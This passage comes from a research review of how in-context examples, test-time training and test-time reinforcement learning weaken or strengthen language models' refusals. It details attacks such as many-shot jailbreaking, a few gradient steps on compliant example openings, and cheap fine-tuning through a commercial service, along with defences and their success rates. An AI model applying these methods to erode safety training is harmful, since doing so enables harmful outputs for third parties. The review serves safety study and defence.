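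Plain many-shot attacks have become less effective on recent commercial models. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (Polyakov and Kuznetsov, 2026) found that GPT-5.4 resisted harmful examples in a plain question-and-answer format, but that a few examples framed differently still worked some of the time on four of ten OpenAI models.

### Context as a weight update

Many-shot jailbreaking resembles fine-tuning on harmful examples, and one theory offers limited support for the comparison. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) showed that a prompt has the same effect on one layer of a model as a particular change to that layer's weights.

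A language model is a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer mixes information from earlier tokens into the current one, and a feedforward network then multiplies the result by a weight matrix W. When the model reads only the final request, the input to W is a. Adding a long set of examples changes the attention layer's output, so the input to W becomes a + Δa and its output becomes W(a + Δa).

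Now remove the examples and ask which change to the weights, ΔW, would produce the same output from the old input:

(W + ΔW)a = W(a + Δa).

Subtracting Wa from both sides leaves ΔW·a = WΔa. One solution is

ΔW = (WΔa)aᵀ / ‖a‖².

Multiplying the formula's ΔW by a gives WΔa, as required, because aᵀa equals ‖a‖² and cancels the denominator. For example, suppose W has rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), with a = (2, 0) and Δa = (0, 1). With the context, the output is W(2, 1) = (4, 1). The formula gives a ΔW with rows (1, 0) and (0.5, 0), and W + ΔW also maps the original input (2, 0) to (4, 1).

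This ΔW has rank one because every column is a multiple of the same vector, WΔa. Of the many matrices that satisfy the equation, it has the smallest sum of squared entries, and it doesn't change W's effect on vectors perpendicular to the vector a. Complete models also have shortcuts around each layer and rescale the numbers between layers. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the result to such blocks, at any depth and token position, by also changing a bias term. Both groups confirmed the algebra numerically on small transformers trained for linear regression.

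The identity does not show that a model runs gradient descent as it reads. Dherin and colleagues rewrite the token-by-token changes as gradient steps, but they point out that any sequence of additive changes, W₁ = W₀ + G₀ and so on, can be written this way if one is free to choose a new loss for each step. The result is more interesting if that loss corresponds to the task in the prompt, which they prove for a simplified form of attention with specially chosen weights. For ordinary attention, they report experiments, again on linear regression, in which the implied updates pointed in nearly the same direction as those from real fine-tuning.

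The implied weight change lasts only as long as the examples stay in the context. The computer never calculates ΔW, and W doesn't change. Without the examples, Δa is zero and so is ΔW. The formula also depends on a, so each token has its own ΔW, and no single fixed update reproduces the prompt's effect exactly for every request. Dherin and colleagues fit one fixed matrix that approximates a context's effect across many queries in a one-layer model. Storing such a matrix in the weights would be a real update, which would persist after the context was cleared and remain until the weights were reset.

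The identity is also limited as an explanation of jailbreaking because it holds for every prompt, even in a model with random weights. A prompt that strengthens refusal also has a rank-one ΔW. Having the same rank is therefore not enough to connect this result with the rank-one edit that removes the refusal direction. The effect on refusal depends on where ΔW points, which the identity leaves open.

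Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, tracked the activations of a fixed harmful request in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B as they raised the number of harmful examples before it from 1 to 16. In a two-dimensional projection, the activations moved step by step from the region of harmful requests to that of harmless ones. Chen and colleagues call this implicit malicious fine-tuning. The drift is evidence about how the attack works, but their proof that it equals fine-tuning is weak. They define the activation in context as the activation after a gradient step on the harmful examples, which assumes the equivalence they set out to prove.

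### Context as evidence

A rival account treats the examples as evidence about which kind of text the model is continuing. In the version by Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, a model has a safe mode and a harmful mode, and safety training makes the harmful one improbable without removing it. Let λ be the probability of the harmful mode before any examples. By Bayes' rule, each example dᵢ then adds to its log-odds:

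log-odds of harmful mode = log(λ/(1 − λ)) + Σ log[P(dᵢ | harmful) / P(dᵢ | safe)],

where each probability also takes account of the examples before dᵢ. A harmful example is likelier under the harmful mode, so its term is positive, while a refusal contributes a negative one.

Suppose λ is 0.1%, so the log-odds of the harmful mode start at −6.9, and each harmful example adds 0.1 to them. The probability of the harmful mode is then 5% after 40 examples, 50% after 69, and 96% after 100. This S-shaped curve explains why an attack can seem to fail completely and then succeed within a few dozen more examples.

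On this account, safety training lowers λ. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* when they compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The tuned model started with a lower probability of harmful behaviour, but with enough examples the probability came close to 1 in both versions.

In this simple form, the Bayesian account predicts much weaker protection from safety training than the power law does. Cutting λ tenfold in the example above, to 0.01%, moves the halfway point only from 69 examples to 92. Real models seem to fall between the two. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, needed a version in which later examples count for less than earlier ones. They fitted it to yes-or-no questions about five personas,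 and it predicted Llama-3.1-8B's probabilities on held-out data with an average correlation of 0.98. They also added vectors to the model's activations, which shifted the curves as a change in λ would.

A good fit doesn't establish that models reason this way. Arora and colleagues tested their Bayesian formula against a power law and two other curves on seven instruction-tuned models. The average error was 0.163 for the Bayesian formula and 0.168 for the power law, and most differences between the curves were not statistically significant. They say they have not proved that models are Bayesian learners. On small models trained on artificial data, the Bayesian formula predicted better than the others when fitted to only the first 5% of the curve, which is a more demanding test.

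Zhang and colleagues found that the activations of Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles images and text, fitted two clusters better than one, three or four under different prompts. The two clusters might, however, only reflect prompts that leaned towards one behaviour or the other. In mixed prompts, ordinary helpful examples count as evidence for safety in Gemma and Llama but carry almost no weight in OLMo, so the weight of each kind of example has to be measured separately for each model.

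The two accounts can both be true. The rank-one identity describes what happens inside a layer and always holds, while the Bayesian account makes predictions about behaviour that could be wrong. But they suggest different effects for inference-time updates. If reading an example were a form of training on it, taking gradient steps on the same example might add little. On the Bayesian view, reading an example supplies temporary evidence, while training on it can change λ until a reset. Antonelli and colleagues compared reading and training directly by giving models the same five examples as text and as training data.

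### Defences in the prompt

A provider that cannot retrain a model can still alter the prompt before the model reads it. Anil and colleagues tried this against a 205-example attack that succeeded 61% of the time. Adding examples of refusal before the prompt lowered the rate only to 54%. Adding warnings before and after the prompt lowered it to 2%, but the researchers did not measure how much the warnings would worsen the model's responses in ordinary use.

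Ackerman and Panickssery tried removing the markers that separate a user's turns from the assistant's, so that an attacker had to make up substitutes. In three of their four datasets, this alone stopped the jailbreaks at the longest prompts tested. Anil and colleagues found that changing the markers, if anything, made the attack on Claude 2.0 stronger. In both studies, the slope on the insult data stayed about the same, so the results differ in how much the original markers help an attacker at the outset. That probably depends on how each model was trained to use them.

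SafeEnd, a method from Chen and colleagues, adds one fixed example of a harmful request being refused after the user's request. It needs no access to the weights. On the HarmBench benchmark, it lowered the attack success rate of many-shot jailbreaking on all four models in the main test.

| Model | ASR without the added example | ASR with it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% | 3.5% |
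| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 4.2% |

It is unclear how many harmful examples produced the rates measured without the defence. The number is given as 32 throughout the main results, but the same rates appear in a later test at 64 examples for Llama (63.5%) and 256 for Qwen (39.5%). With the defence, the rates stayed at or below about 4% from 32 to 256 examples.

The added example took only about 0.05 seconds per query on Llama, and the share of harmless requests that Llama refused rose from 9.0% to 9.2% on one test and from 8.0% to 8.4% on another. On the second test, Qwen's refusal rate rose from 1.6% to 3.2%. With MUSE, a defence that fine-tunes the model, attacks on Llama still succeeded 25% of the time, and refusals of harmless requests rose to 28% on the first test.

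The effect depended mostly on where the safety example was placed. The same example lowered Llama's ASR only to 58.0% at the start of the prompt and to 42.5% in the middle. Chen and colleagues explain the defence as an opposite update that cancels the drift in how the model represents the request. But in these models each token's activations depend only on the tokens before it, so text placed after the request cannot change the request's own activations. The added refusal has to work through the tokens that follow it. A simpler explanation is that recent examples have more influence. Dai and Patel found a strong recency effect when they reordered the examples in their mixed prompts.

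Adding safe examples to every prompt can also make a model worse at ordinary tasks. When Zhang and colleagues added eight benign examples this way, the average benchmark score fell from 79.1 to 76.8 for Qwen3-VL-30B and from 59.2 to 56.1 for the 2-billion-parameter version. They therefore added a detector that estimates the risk of each prompt. Low-risk prompts go through unchanged, the most dangerous get an immediate refusal, and only the uncertain ones receive the extra examples.

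## Gradient updates on a user's prompt or examples

Test-time training (TTT) trains a model on the prompt, or on examples that come with it, before the model answers. Without this training, examples in a prompt affect the model only while they are in its context. Researchers developed TTT to make models more capable, but an attacker can use the same procedure with different text.

### What test-time training is for

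Language models often fail to learn an unfamiliar task from a few examples in a prompt. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) also trained models on the examples. Their main test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles, each illustrating a hidden rule with two to seven pairs of coloured grids. For each puzzle, their system turned the given pairs into up to 250 practice problems by holding one pair back as the question and by flipping, rotating or recolouring the grids. It then trained a new LoRA adapter on these problems for a few gradient steps and answered the puzzle.

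This raised a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy from 5% to 29% on a sample of 80 puzzles. An 8-billion-parameter model reached 53.0% on the public validation set. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, a model with ten examples in its prompt scored 50.5%, and training on the same ten examples raised the score to 57.8%.

If the user supplies no examples, a system can retrieve some. In *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe an approach by Hardt and Sun that searches a large collection for the passages most similar to a request and trains the model on them. Their own method, TLM, trains the model only on the incoming questions, by lowering their perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts a text.

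It is not obvious why learning to predict a question should improve the answer. Hu and colleagues offer a first-order argument. Let gₓ be the direction in weight space that most quickly raises the probability of the question x, and g_y the direction that does the same for the answer y given x. A small step of size η along gₓ changes the answer's log-probability by about

η (gₓ · g_y),

which is positive whenever the two directions broadly agree. Hu and colleagues measured this product for Llama-3.1-8B on 400 batches of specialist questions with correct answers, and it was non-negative in 98.75% of them. TLM improved performance on specialist knowledge by at least 20%.

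Many TTT designs need a model built for the purpose, but newer ones work on models that developers have already released. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (Ouyang, Cai and Hu, 2026) updates some of a model's weights as it reads a long prompt, using the model's own internal state at the next token as the training target. This raised scores on a long-context benchmark by 2.9 to 4.1 points for four models from three families. Anyone who hosts a safety-trained open model could add such updates without rebuilding it.

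How much to train remains a design question. *A Decision-Theoretic View of Test-Time Training* (2026) examines when updating on a prompt beats in-context learning, how many steps to take and which parameters to change. *Agentic-TTT* (2026) adds the choice between updating the model and answering with it frozen. These choices also affect how much an update can change the model's refusal behavior.

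### Three losses and what each one teaches

Antonelli and colleagues tested seven open-weight chat models: Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Gemma 7B, and four Qwen models with 1.5 to 32 billion. For each of 50 harmful requests, they took one, two, five or ten gradient steps, sampled ten answers from the updated model, and then reset the weights. An answer counted as a success only if it was harmful and coherent. They trained LoRA adapters on all seven models and, in separate runs, trained all the weights of the five smallest.

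The first loss uses only the prompt:

L(prompt) = −log P(x | θ),

where x is the harmful request. Each step makes the words of the request easier to predict. The loss contains no answer, so it gives the model no direct signal about whether to comply, and any effect on refusal is a by-product of changing shared weights.

Hu and colleagues' argument helps to show why that by-product is hard to predict. A harmful request has two kinds of plausible reply, a compliant one c and a refusal r. One step on the request changes the log-odds of c against r by about

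η gₓ · (g_c − g_r).

Learning to predict the request may raise the probability of both replies, and only the difference between the two increases matters. The measurements on specialist questions compared each question with its correct answer, so they don't show which reply would gain more here. That could differ between models.

The second loss uses example pairs that come with the request:

L(examples) = −Σ log P(xᵢ, yᵢ | θ), summed over i = 1 to 5.

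Each xᵢ is a different harmful request, and each yᵢ is only the first 10 to 20 tokens of a compliant reply. In these tokens, the assistant agrees to help and restates the request. The examples contain no harmful instructions and never include the request under test. They teach the model to begin its replies to harmful requests by agreeing.

The third loss trains on a target opening for the request itself:

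L(opening) = −log P(y | x, θ),

where y is again a short agreement. This raises the probability of exactly the opening that the attacker wants. That can be enough, since Kazdan and colleagues found that a safety-trained Llama model usually answers harmfully once it fails to open with a refusal.

The target opening is the least realistic of the three set-ups for a chat service. Antonelli and colleagues present it as a supervised counterpart to methods that update a model on its own attempts, such as test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), but users of those methods supply a question and cannot dictate how the answer begins. The results for this loss are best read as a measure of how much a few well-targeted gradient steps can change a model.

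### Results with examples or a target opening

The table gives the average ASR@10 across the seven models with LoRA adapters, worked out from the results for each model.

| Gradient steps | Prompt only | Five examples | Target opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 1 | 12.9% | 42.9% | 54.3% |
| 2 | 9.7% | 74.9% | 80.9% |
| 5 | 7.4% | 94.9% | 89.4% |
| 10 | 5.7% | 90.0% | 88.6% |
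| Each model's best | 17.1% | 95.1% | 93.4% |

The study's headline figures of 17%, 95% and 93% come from the last row, which uses the step count that worked best on each model. Five steps gave nearly the same averages for examples and target openings. The attacks seldom needed all ten tries, since about three-quarters of individual answers were harmful with either loss at each model's best step count.

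The attack took more steps to work on the two largest models. After one step on the examples, ASR@10 was 10% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 0% for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3. After five steps, it was 94% and 78%. Antonelli and colleagues adapted the training settings from the smaller models instead of tuning them for these two, so an attacker who tuned them might need fewer steps.

Training only an adapter gave no protection. On the five smaller models, the average best ASR@10 with examples was 98.8% whether the researchers trained an adapter or all the weights. Hu and colleagues chose LoRA for TLM because it reduces forgetting of general knowledge, but it evidently does not preserve refusal in the same way when the training data directly contradicts it.

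One example was often enough to erode safety training. After five LoRA steps on a single pair, ASR@10 was 98% for Llama 3 8B and 100% for Qwen3 8B. Gemma 7B was more resistant, at 48% with one example and 94% with five.

The examples did not need to match the request's subject either. Antonelli and colleagues sorted the 50 requests into crime, cyberattacks, harassment, misinformation and violence, then trained four models on five examples from one category and tested them on every category. Average ASR@10 exceeded 85% for almost every combination. Examples about misinformation transferred least well, perhaps because the models already refused such requests less firmly. In many-shot jailbreaking, however, examples that were all about discrimination did not get the model to comply with requests about deception. A habit of agreeing learned through training seems to carry over to more subjects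 than a pattern the model has only read in its prompt, although the two studies used different models and different kinds of example.

Two other sets of requests produced similar results for examples and target openings. One was JailbreakBench, which has 100 harmful requests across ten categories, and the other had 48 requests about weapons, explosives and illegal drugs.

| Test set | No update | Prompt only | Five examples | Target opening |
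|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main set (50 requests) | 4.0% | 17.1% | 95.1% | 93.4% |
| JailbreakBench (100) | 4.7% | 23.3% | 85.9% | 88.6% |
| Weapons, explosives and drugs (48) | 30.4% | 52.1% | 96.1% | 97.3% |

These are again average ASR@10 figures with LoRA at each model's best step count. The high starting rate in the last row comes mainly from the two Qwen2.5 models, which answered more than 80% of those requests at least once before any update. Antonelli and colleagues conclude that TTT can unlock dangerous technical knowledge. The judge's instructions covered whether an answer gave specific harmful details but not whether those details were correct, so the figures are a better measure of willingness to answer than of usable help.

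TTT can also be combined with an ordinary jailbreak. On Llama 3 8B, an adversarial prompt that included a machine-searched suffix had an ASR@10 of 68% on the frozen model. One training step on the five examples, with the request worded plainly, gave an ASR@10 of 4% or lower. Combining the two gave 72%, only two more successful requests than the adversarial prompt alone. After five steps, nearly every request succeeded with or without the adversarial prompt.

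### Reading five examples and training on them

Antonelli and colleagues ran a control to separate the effect of the weight updates from that of the examples. They left the weights unchanged and placed the same five pairs in the prompt as earlier turns of the conversation. The average ASR@10 was 10.9%, compared with 94.9% after five LoRA steps on those pairs with no examples in the prompt.

Five of the seven models gave no harmful answers with the examples in the prompt. The 10.9% average came entirely from Gemma 7B (42%) and Qwen2.5 1.5B (34%). So for most of these models, the update accounts for the loss of refusal.

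In theory, a prompt's effect on one layer equals that of a particular weight change, but this does not make reading five examples equivalent to training on them. The experiment compares the two unevenly, because five training steps go over the same examples five times, with settings the researchers chose for breaking refusal. A single step is a closer match, and it produced an average of 42.9%, with almost no change in Llama 3 8B or the larger Qwen3. On Gemma 7B, reading the examples did more damage than one LoRA step, which produced 24%.

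The control also used far fewer examples than a many-shot jailbreak. In Anil and colleagues' tests, the attack failed on Claude 2.0 with five examples and worked consistently with 256. Those examples contained complete harmful answers, while the control's examples stopped after an opening. The 10.9% result therefore shows that a few short examples are a weak attack on frozen weights. A longer prompt might have come much closer to the effect of training, but Antonelli and colleagues did not test one.

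Training clearly reduces how much text an attacker must supply. A many-shot jailbreak needs a long context and hundreds of written answers, while one or a few pairs, each a couple of sentences long, were enough here. A provider that limits prompt length to prevent many-shot attacks would gain little protection if it also trained on users' examples.

### Training on the prompt alone

The prompt-only result matters most for ordinary services because the user supplies no training examples and may not know that an update is taking place. Antonelli and colleagues conclude from it that updating alone is enough to erode safety training. In an earlier workshop version, *Test-Time Training Undermines Existing Safety Guardrails*, they made the stronger claim that TTT "consistently improves" the attack success rate, but the results for individual models are much less consistent.

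| Model (LoRA, ASR@10) | No update | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8% | 26% | 12% | 10% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2% | 38% | 16% | 4% | 14% |
| Gemma 7B | 10% | 6% | 8% | 8% | 4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2% | 0% | 22% | 22% | 2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 16% | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 4% | 4% | 6% | 4% | 8% |

The 17% is an average of the best result from each of seven models, and the models reached those results at different step counts. A provider would have to choose its settings in advance. When every model took the same number of steps, the average was highest after one step, at 12.9%. After ten steps it was 5.7%, close to the starting 4.0%.

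Taking the highest of several measurements also inflates the result by chance. If a model's true ASR@10 were 4% at every step count and failures fell on requests at random, the highest of four measurements on 50 requests would still average about 7%. Selection therefore explains only part of the rise from 4% to 17%. Qwen2.5 7B gave a harmful answer to one request out of 50 before the update and to 19 after one step. The same models also weakened on JailbreakBench, where the highest result rose from 6% to 46% for Qwen2.5 7B, from 0% to 29% for Qwen3 8B and from 0% to 24% for Llama 3 8B.

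The two largest models barely changed on either of those test sets. Their settings were untuned, but the same settings produced 94% and 78% when the training data was five examples, so the updates were strong enough to remove refusal. Training on the prompt did not push the models to refuse less.

There are exceptions on the weapons, explosives and drugs set. The larger Qwen3 rose from 10% to 25%, or from 5 requests to 12. Gemma 7B went from 6% to 75% after a single step on all its weights, though with an adapter it never exceeded its starting rate on the main set. Qwen3 8B rose from 19% to 85% after one LoRA step and fell to 0% after five. These swings suggest that the effect depends heavily on the combination of model, settings and request.

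The decline from one step to ten doesn't show that further training restores refusal. Antonelli and colleagues chose settings separately for each smaller model at each step count, based on how well the target-opening attack worked. Longer runs generally had lower learning rates, so ten steps were not ten times as much training as one. Llama 3 8B had its highest learning rate in the two-step run, which was also the first to weaken its refusals. Long training on one prompt can also make a model produce broken text, which counts as safe.

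These results may understate or overstate the risk in real services. Nobody tuned the settings for the prompt-only loss, so a worse result may be possible. But a provider would choose settings that improve answers, and might never use the large single steps that caused most of the damage here.

The prompts in this test were also plain requests. Next-token prediction trains on everything in a prompt, so if a user included written answers, the model would be trained on those too, making prompt-only TTT more like few-shot TTT. Antonelli and colleagues allow for crafted prompts in their threat model but did not test the prompt-only loss with them.

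The experiment supports only the narrower claim that an update on a plainly worded harmful request can weaken refusal in several small models under some settings. It cannot show that updating weakens refusal regardless of the text used, because every prompt-only run trained on the same request that the model then had to answer. Testing that would require a comparison with updates on other text.

### Changing the text behind the update

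Feng and colleagues made that comparison in November 2026, in the closest independent test of question-only updates. Their session-long updates follow TLM. The adapter trains on eleven queries that escalate from a harmless question towards a harmful request, and the model then answers that request. To test whether the content of the training text mattered, they kept the conversation the same and replaced the text used for the updates.

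| Text used for the updates | Average change in ASR@10 against no updates |
|---|---|
| The attack's own queries | +22.25 points |
| Harmful queries on a different topic | +4.5 points |
| Harmless queries on the same topic | −0.25 points |
| Ordinary instructions | −0.25 points |

The averages cover four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Results for individual models varied more, from −11 to +10 points with harmless text, but in no consistent direction. On this evidence, a few updates erode refusal only when the text is harmful and close to the final request.

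Results from two other attacks support that reading. Both pursue the harmful goal through questions that look harmless, so the adapter trains on text with no explicit harmful request. Turning updates on changed ASR@10 by −16 to +4 points with one attack, and with the other, no model changed by more than 2.5 points on any measure.

The changed weights raised compliance even without the conversation. When Feng and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B the final request with no history, ASR@10 was 5% with the original weights and 35% with the session's adapter. But the effect was mostly limited to that session's request. When the model gave its single most likely answer, the adapter raised compliance with its own session's request from 1% to 8%, but with the other 99 requests only to 2.1%. Training on example pairs, by contrast, had made the model comply with whole categories of harmful requests at once.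 This is likely because examples can teach a general habit of agreeing, while questions mostly teach the model about their subject.

Updates also had an indirect effect, because they changed the model's earlier replies, which stayed in the conversation and influenced the last answer. With the original weights restored for the final turn, ASR@10 was 80% when the history came from an updated session and 67% when it came from one with frozen weights. Comparing whole conversations with and without updates therefore measures the combined effect of the changed weights and the changed context.

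One of Feng and colleagues' controls nearly repeats the prompt-only experiment. They sent the final harmful request at every turn, so the adapter trained eleven times on exactly the text that the model then answered. ASR@10 changed by no more than 2 points on three models and rose from 4% to 26% on Llama-3.1-8B. Unlike in Antonelli and colleagues' single-turn design, the model's earlier replies, mostly refusals, remained in the conversation and may have made further refusals more likely. Both experiments still showed a clear rise in a Llama model of about the same size and little or none in the other models.

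Together with the earlier study, this suggests that harmless users are fairly safe when the system resets after each request, because an ordinary question contains nothing harmful for the model to learn.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Antonelli and colleagues argue that updates that remove refusal make a model more compliant in general, rather than disturbing its judgement in less predictable ways. They tested the updated models on 100 harmless requests from JailbreakBench, which cover the same topics as the harmful ones, and report that refusals consistently fell as the number of steps rose.

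Some of their results fit that description. Five gradient steps on five examples, updating all the weights, cut Qwen3 8B's refusal rate from 12.8% to 0.1%. But the refusal rate rose in 47 of the 96 combinations of model, step count and training method that used examples or a target opening.

| Model and update | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, target opening, 1 step, all weights | 13.1% | 75.5% |
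| Llama 3 8B, target opening, 5 steps, LoRA | 30.0% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3 8B, five examples, 1 step, LoRA | 12.8% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, five examples, 5 steps, LoRA | 30.0% | 57.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, target opening, 10 steps, LoRA | 2.4% | 38.4% |

Refusal rates did not change steadily with more training either. Qwen3 8B refused 61.0% of the time after one step on the examples and 2.5% after two. Llama 3 8B's refusal rate rose from 7.6% after two steps to 57.8% after five, then fell to 16.2% after ten. Training on the prompt alone changed refusal rates much less, usually lowering them slightly.

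The fourth row is especially hard to explain as a general increase in compliance. In that setting, 61.6% of Llama 3 8B's answers to harmful JailbreakBench requests were harmful, yet it refused more than half of the harmless requests. The update had made the model worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

Part of the rise in refusals may be a measurement error, because the small language model that classified the responses might have counted incoherent or evasive text as refusals. Such text would still mean the update had made the model worse for ordinary users, and a provider that watched only for a drop in refusals could miss it.

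### The same updates through a fine-tuning service

Antonelli and colleagues repeated the attacks through Tinker, the commercial fine-tuning service, on Qwen3 8B and on GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They did no tuning for the service and used the same learning rate and adapter rank throughout, so the step counts are easier to compare than in the local runs. The attacks failed with fewer than five steps.

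| Model and training data | ASR@10, 5 steps | ASR@10, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, prompt only | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 8B, five examples | 56% | 2% |
| Qwen3 8B, target opening | 86% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, prompt only | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, five examples | 86% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, target opening | 88% | 98% |

GPT-OSS's size did not lastingly protect it against training on examples or target openings, and an attack cost less than two dollars. Prompt-only updates produced no harmful answers from either model in 500 attempts at each step count. In the local runs, prompt-only training had also done little to Qwen3 8B at five or ten steps, though harmful answers rose sharply after a single step.

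The fall from 56% to 2% for Qwen3 8B on examples is odd, since ten local steps on the same kind of data gave 100%. The fixed learning rate on Tinker was higher than in the local ten-step run, so the model may have overfitted until its answers became incoherent. An attacker who could see the outputs would stop training earlier.

These results show what someone with fine-tuning access can do. On a chat service that trained on users' examples, the provider would choose the training settings, so an attack would work only if they were strong enough to erode the model's safety training. Settings that can teach a model a new kind of puzzle from a few examples may well be strong enough.

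## Reinforcement learning on the model's own majority answer

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) makes a model's most common answer to each question even more common. The updates might strengthen refusal in a model that refuses most harmful requests and weaken it in one that mostly complies.

### From a vote to a weight update

The method of Zuo and colleagues takes five steps for each question:

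1. The model samples 64 responses, which differ because generation is partly random.
2. A short program, the extractor, reduces each response to a label. For a maths problem, the label is the final answer.
3. The program counts the labels and treats the most common one as correct.
4. Responses with that label get a reward of 1, and all others get 0.
5. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the weights using 32 of the responses, which makes the rewarded ones more likely.

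The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), scores each response against the others for the same question:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r),

where rᵢ is the reward for response i. The update makes a response more likely if its score is positive and less likely if it is negative. If all the responses earn the same reward, every score is zero and the question has no effect on the weights.

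This method works surprisingly well for mathematics. On the 2024 problems from AIME, a difficult school competition, it raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy from 12.9% to 40.2%. At the start of training, the majority answer was right for only 37% of the problems, but 92% of the individual rewards were right. The model's wrong answers varied so much that even when the majority answer was wrong, most of the others didn't match it and correctly received no reward. How much the answers vary also matters for harmful requests.

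He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what repeated updates of this kind do. Let p be the probability that a response carries the majority label, and let β be the strength of a penalty for drifting away from the current model. The best policy the model could reach under that reward has a new probability p* given by

p*/(1 − p*) = e^(1/β) · p/(1 − p).

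The odds of the majority label grow by a constant factor, which is larger when the penalty is weaker. An actual gradient step produces only part of that increase, but if the same label stays in the majority, repeated steps push p towards 1. He and colleagues also trained a model on 25 maths problems, one at a time, with a related reward for confidence. In 22 cases, training only raised the probability of the answer that was already most likely, whether or not it was correct.

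### Maths problems mixed with harmful prompts

Khattar and colleagues tested how this process affects refusal in five chat models: Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion. They trained on AMC competition problems, either alone or with 60% as many harmful prompts mixed in. The basic run had 250 steps of eight prompts each, with no penalty for drifting from the original model.

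The harmful prompts came from JailbreakV-28k, WildJailbreak, and a set of jailbreaks that other researchers had tuned against the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Khattar and colleagues measured the attack success rate (ASR) on held-out jailbreak prompts using the safety classifier Llama Guard 3.

Training on maths alone changed the ASR by 6 points or less in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and jailbreak set. The exception was Llama 3B on WildJailbreak, where the ASR fell from 35% to 5%.

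In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) report a similar result for Qwen models of 7 and 32 billion parameters trained by reinforcement learning on maths and code with verified answers. They also prove, in a simplified model of text generation, that safety stays the same if a response's chance of earning the reward is statistically independent of whether it is safe. This assumption is reasonable for algebra problems but fails once harmful prompts enter the data, because the reward can then depend directly on whether the model refused.

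With harmful prompts in the mix, the ASR usually fell.

| Model | JailbreakV-28k, before → after | WildJailbreak, before → after | Prompts tuned against Llama 8B, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 27% → 5% | 41% → 3% | 74% → 0% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 22% → 10% | 36% → 2% | 82% → 94% |
| Llama 1B | 9% → 2% | 6% → 1% | 18% → 0% |
| Llama 3B | 5% → 1% | 35% → 16% | 8% → 0% |
| Llama 8B | 1% → 1% | 3% → 0% | 90% → 88% |

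Khattar and colleagues conclude that TTRL amplifies whichever behaviour is most common at the start. The results for Qwen 1.5B fit this well. It initially refused most WildJailbreak prompts, and after TTRL it refused nearly all of them. It already complied with most of the tuned prompts, and TTRL increased that compliance further.

Other rows fit less well. Qwen 0.5B complied with 74% of the tuned prompts before training and with none afterwards. Llama 8B's compliance fell from 90% to 88%. Compliance was the majority behaviour in three of the 15 cases, and it grew in only one of those three. The Llama 3B result on WildJailbreak also fits poorly, for a different reason. Training on maths alone lowered the ASR by 30 points, but training with the harmful prompts added lowered it by only 19.

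### Why refusals can win with a minority of the votes

The updates amplify the most common label, which may not come from the most common behaviour. In these experiments, the extractor used the last token of each response as its label. This suits maths answers that end in a number, but responses to harmful requests have no final answer to extract. Refusals tend to end in the same few stock phrases, while the endings of harmful responses vary widely.

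Suppose a model gives 64 responses to a harmful request. Fifty comply and end in 50 different words, and 14 refuse and end in the same word. That word wins the majority vote with 14 votes, against one for each of the others, although 78% of the responses were compliant. Each refusal gets a reward of 1 and each compliant response gets 0. The mean reward is 0.22 and the standard deviation is 0.41, so the normalized score is about +1.89 for a refusal and −0.53 for a compliant response. The update makes refusals more likely and compliance less likely.

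This can explain how Qwen 0.5B went from 74% to 0%, and Khattar and colleagues use it to explain why safety grew so much more than harm did. It is also consistent with the rise in Qwen 1.5B, because when a model very rarely refuses, a few compliant responses that happen to end alike can outvote the refusals. But predicting which way a particular model would go requires counting its labels, and the account doesn't explain why Llama 8B hardly moved from a similar starting point.

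The safety gain therefore depends on the extractor. An extractor that labelled each response "refuses" or "complies" would give 50 votes for "complies" and 14 for "refuses" in the example, so the same responses would train the model to comply. Developers may well choose an extractor for its accuracy on maths without considering how it handles refusals.

Khattar and colleagues tried one other extractor, which returned an empty label for any response without a number. Safety amplification on JailbreakV-28k was stronger in some preliminary runs and grew with the share of harmful prompts, but the trend wasn't consistent across models and jailbreak sets. One possible explanation for the stronger amplification is that harmful instructions often contain quantities or numbered steps and refusals seldom do. The extractor shouldn't otherwise favour refusal, because it gives refusals and harmful answers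 without numbers the same empty label.

Drawing more responses would not fix the problem. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish voting errors caused by sampling too few responses from a bias that remains however many the model samples, because its most common answer is wrong. A system generally can't detect this bias without outside information. An extractor that splits compliance into dozens of labels creates this kind of bias.

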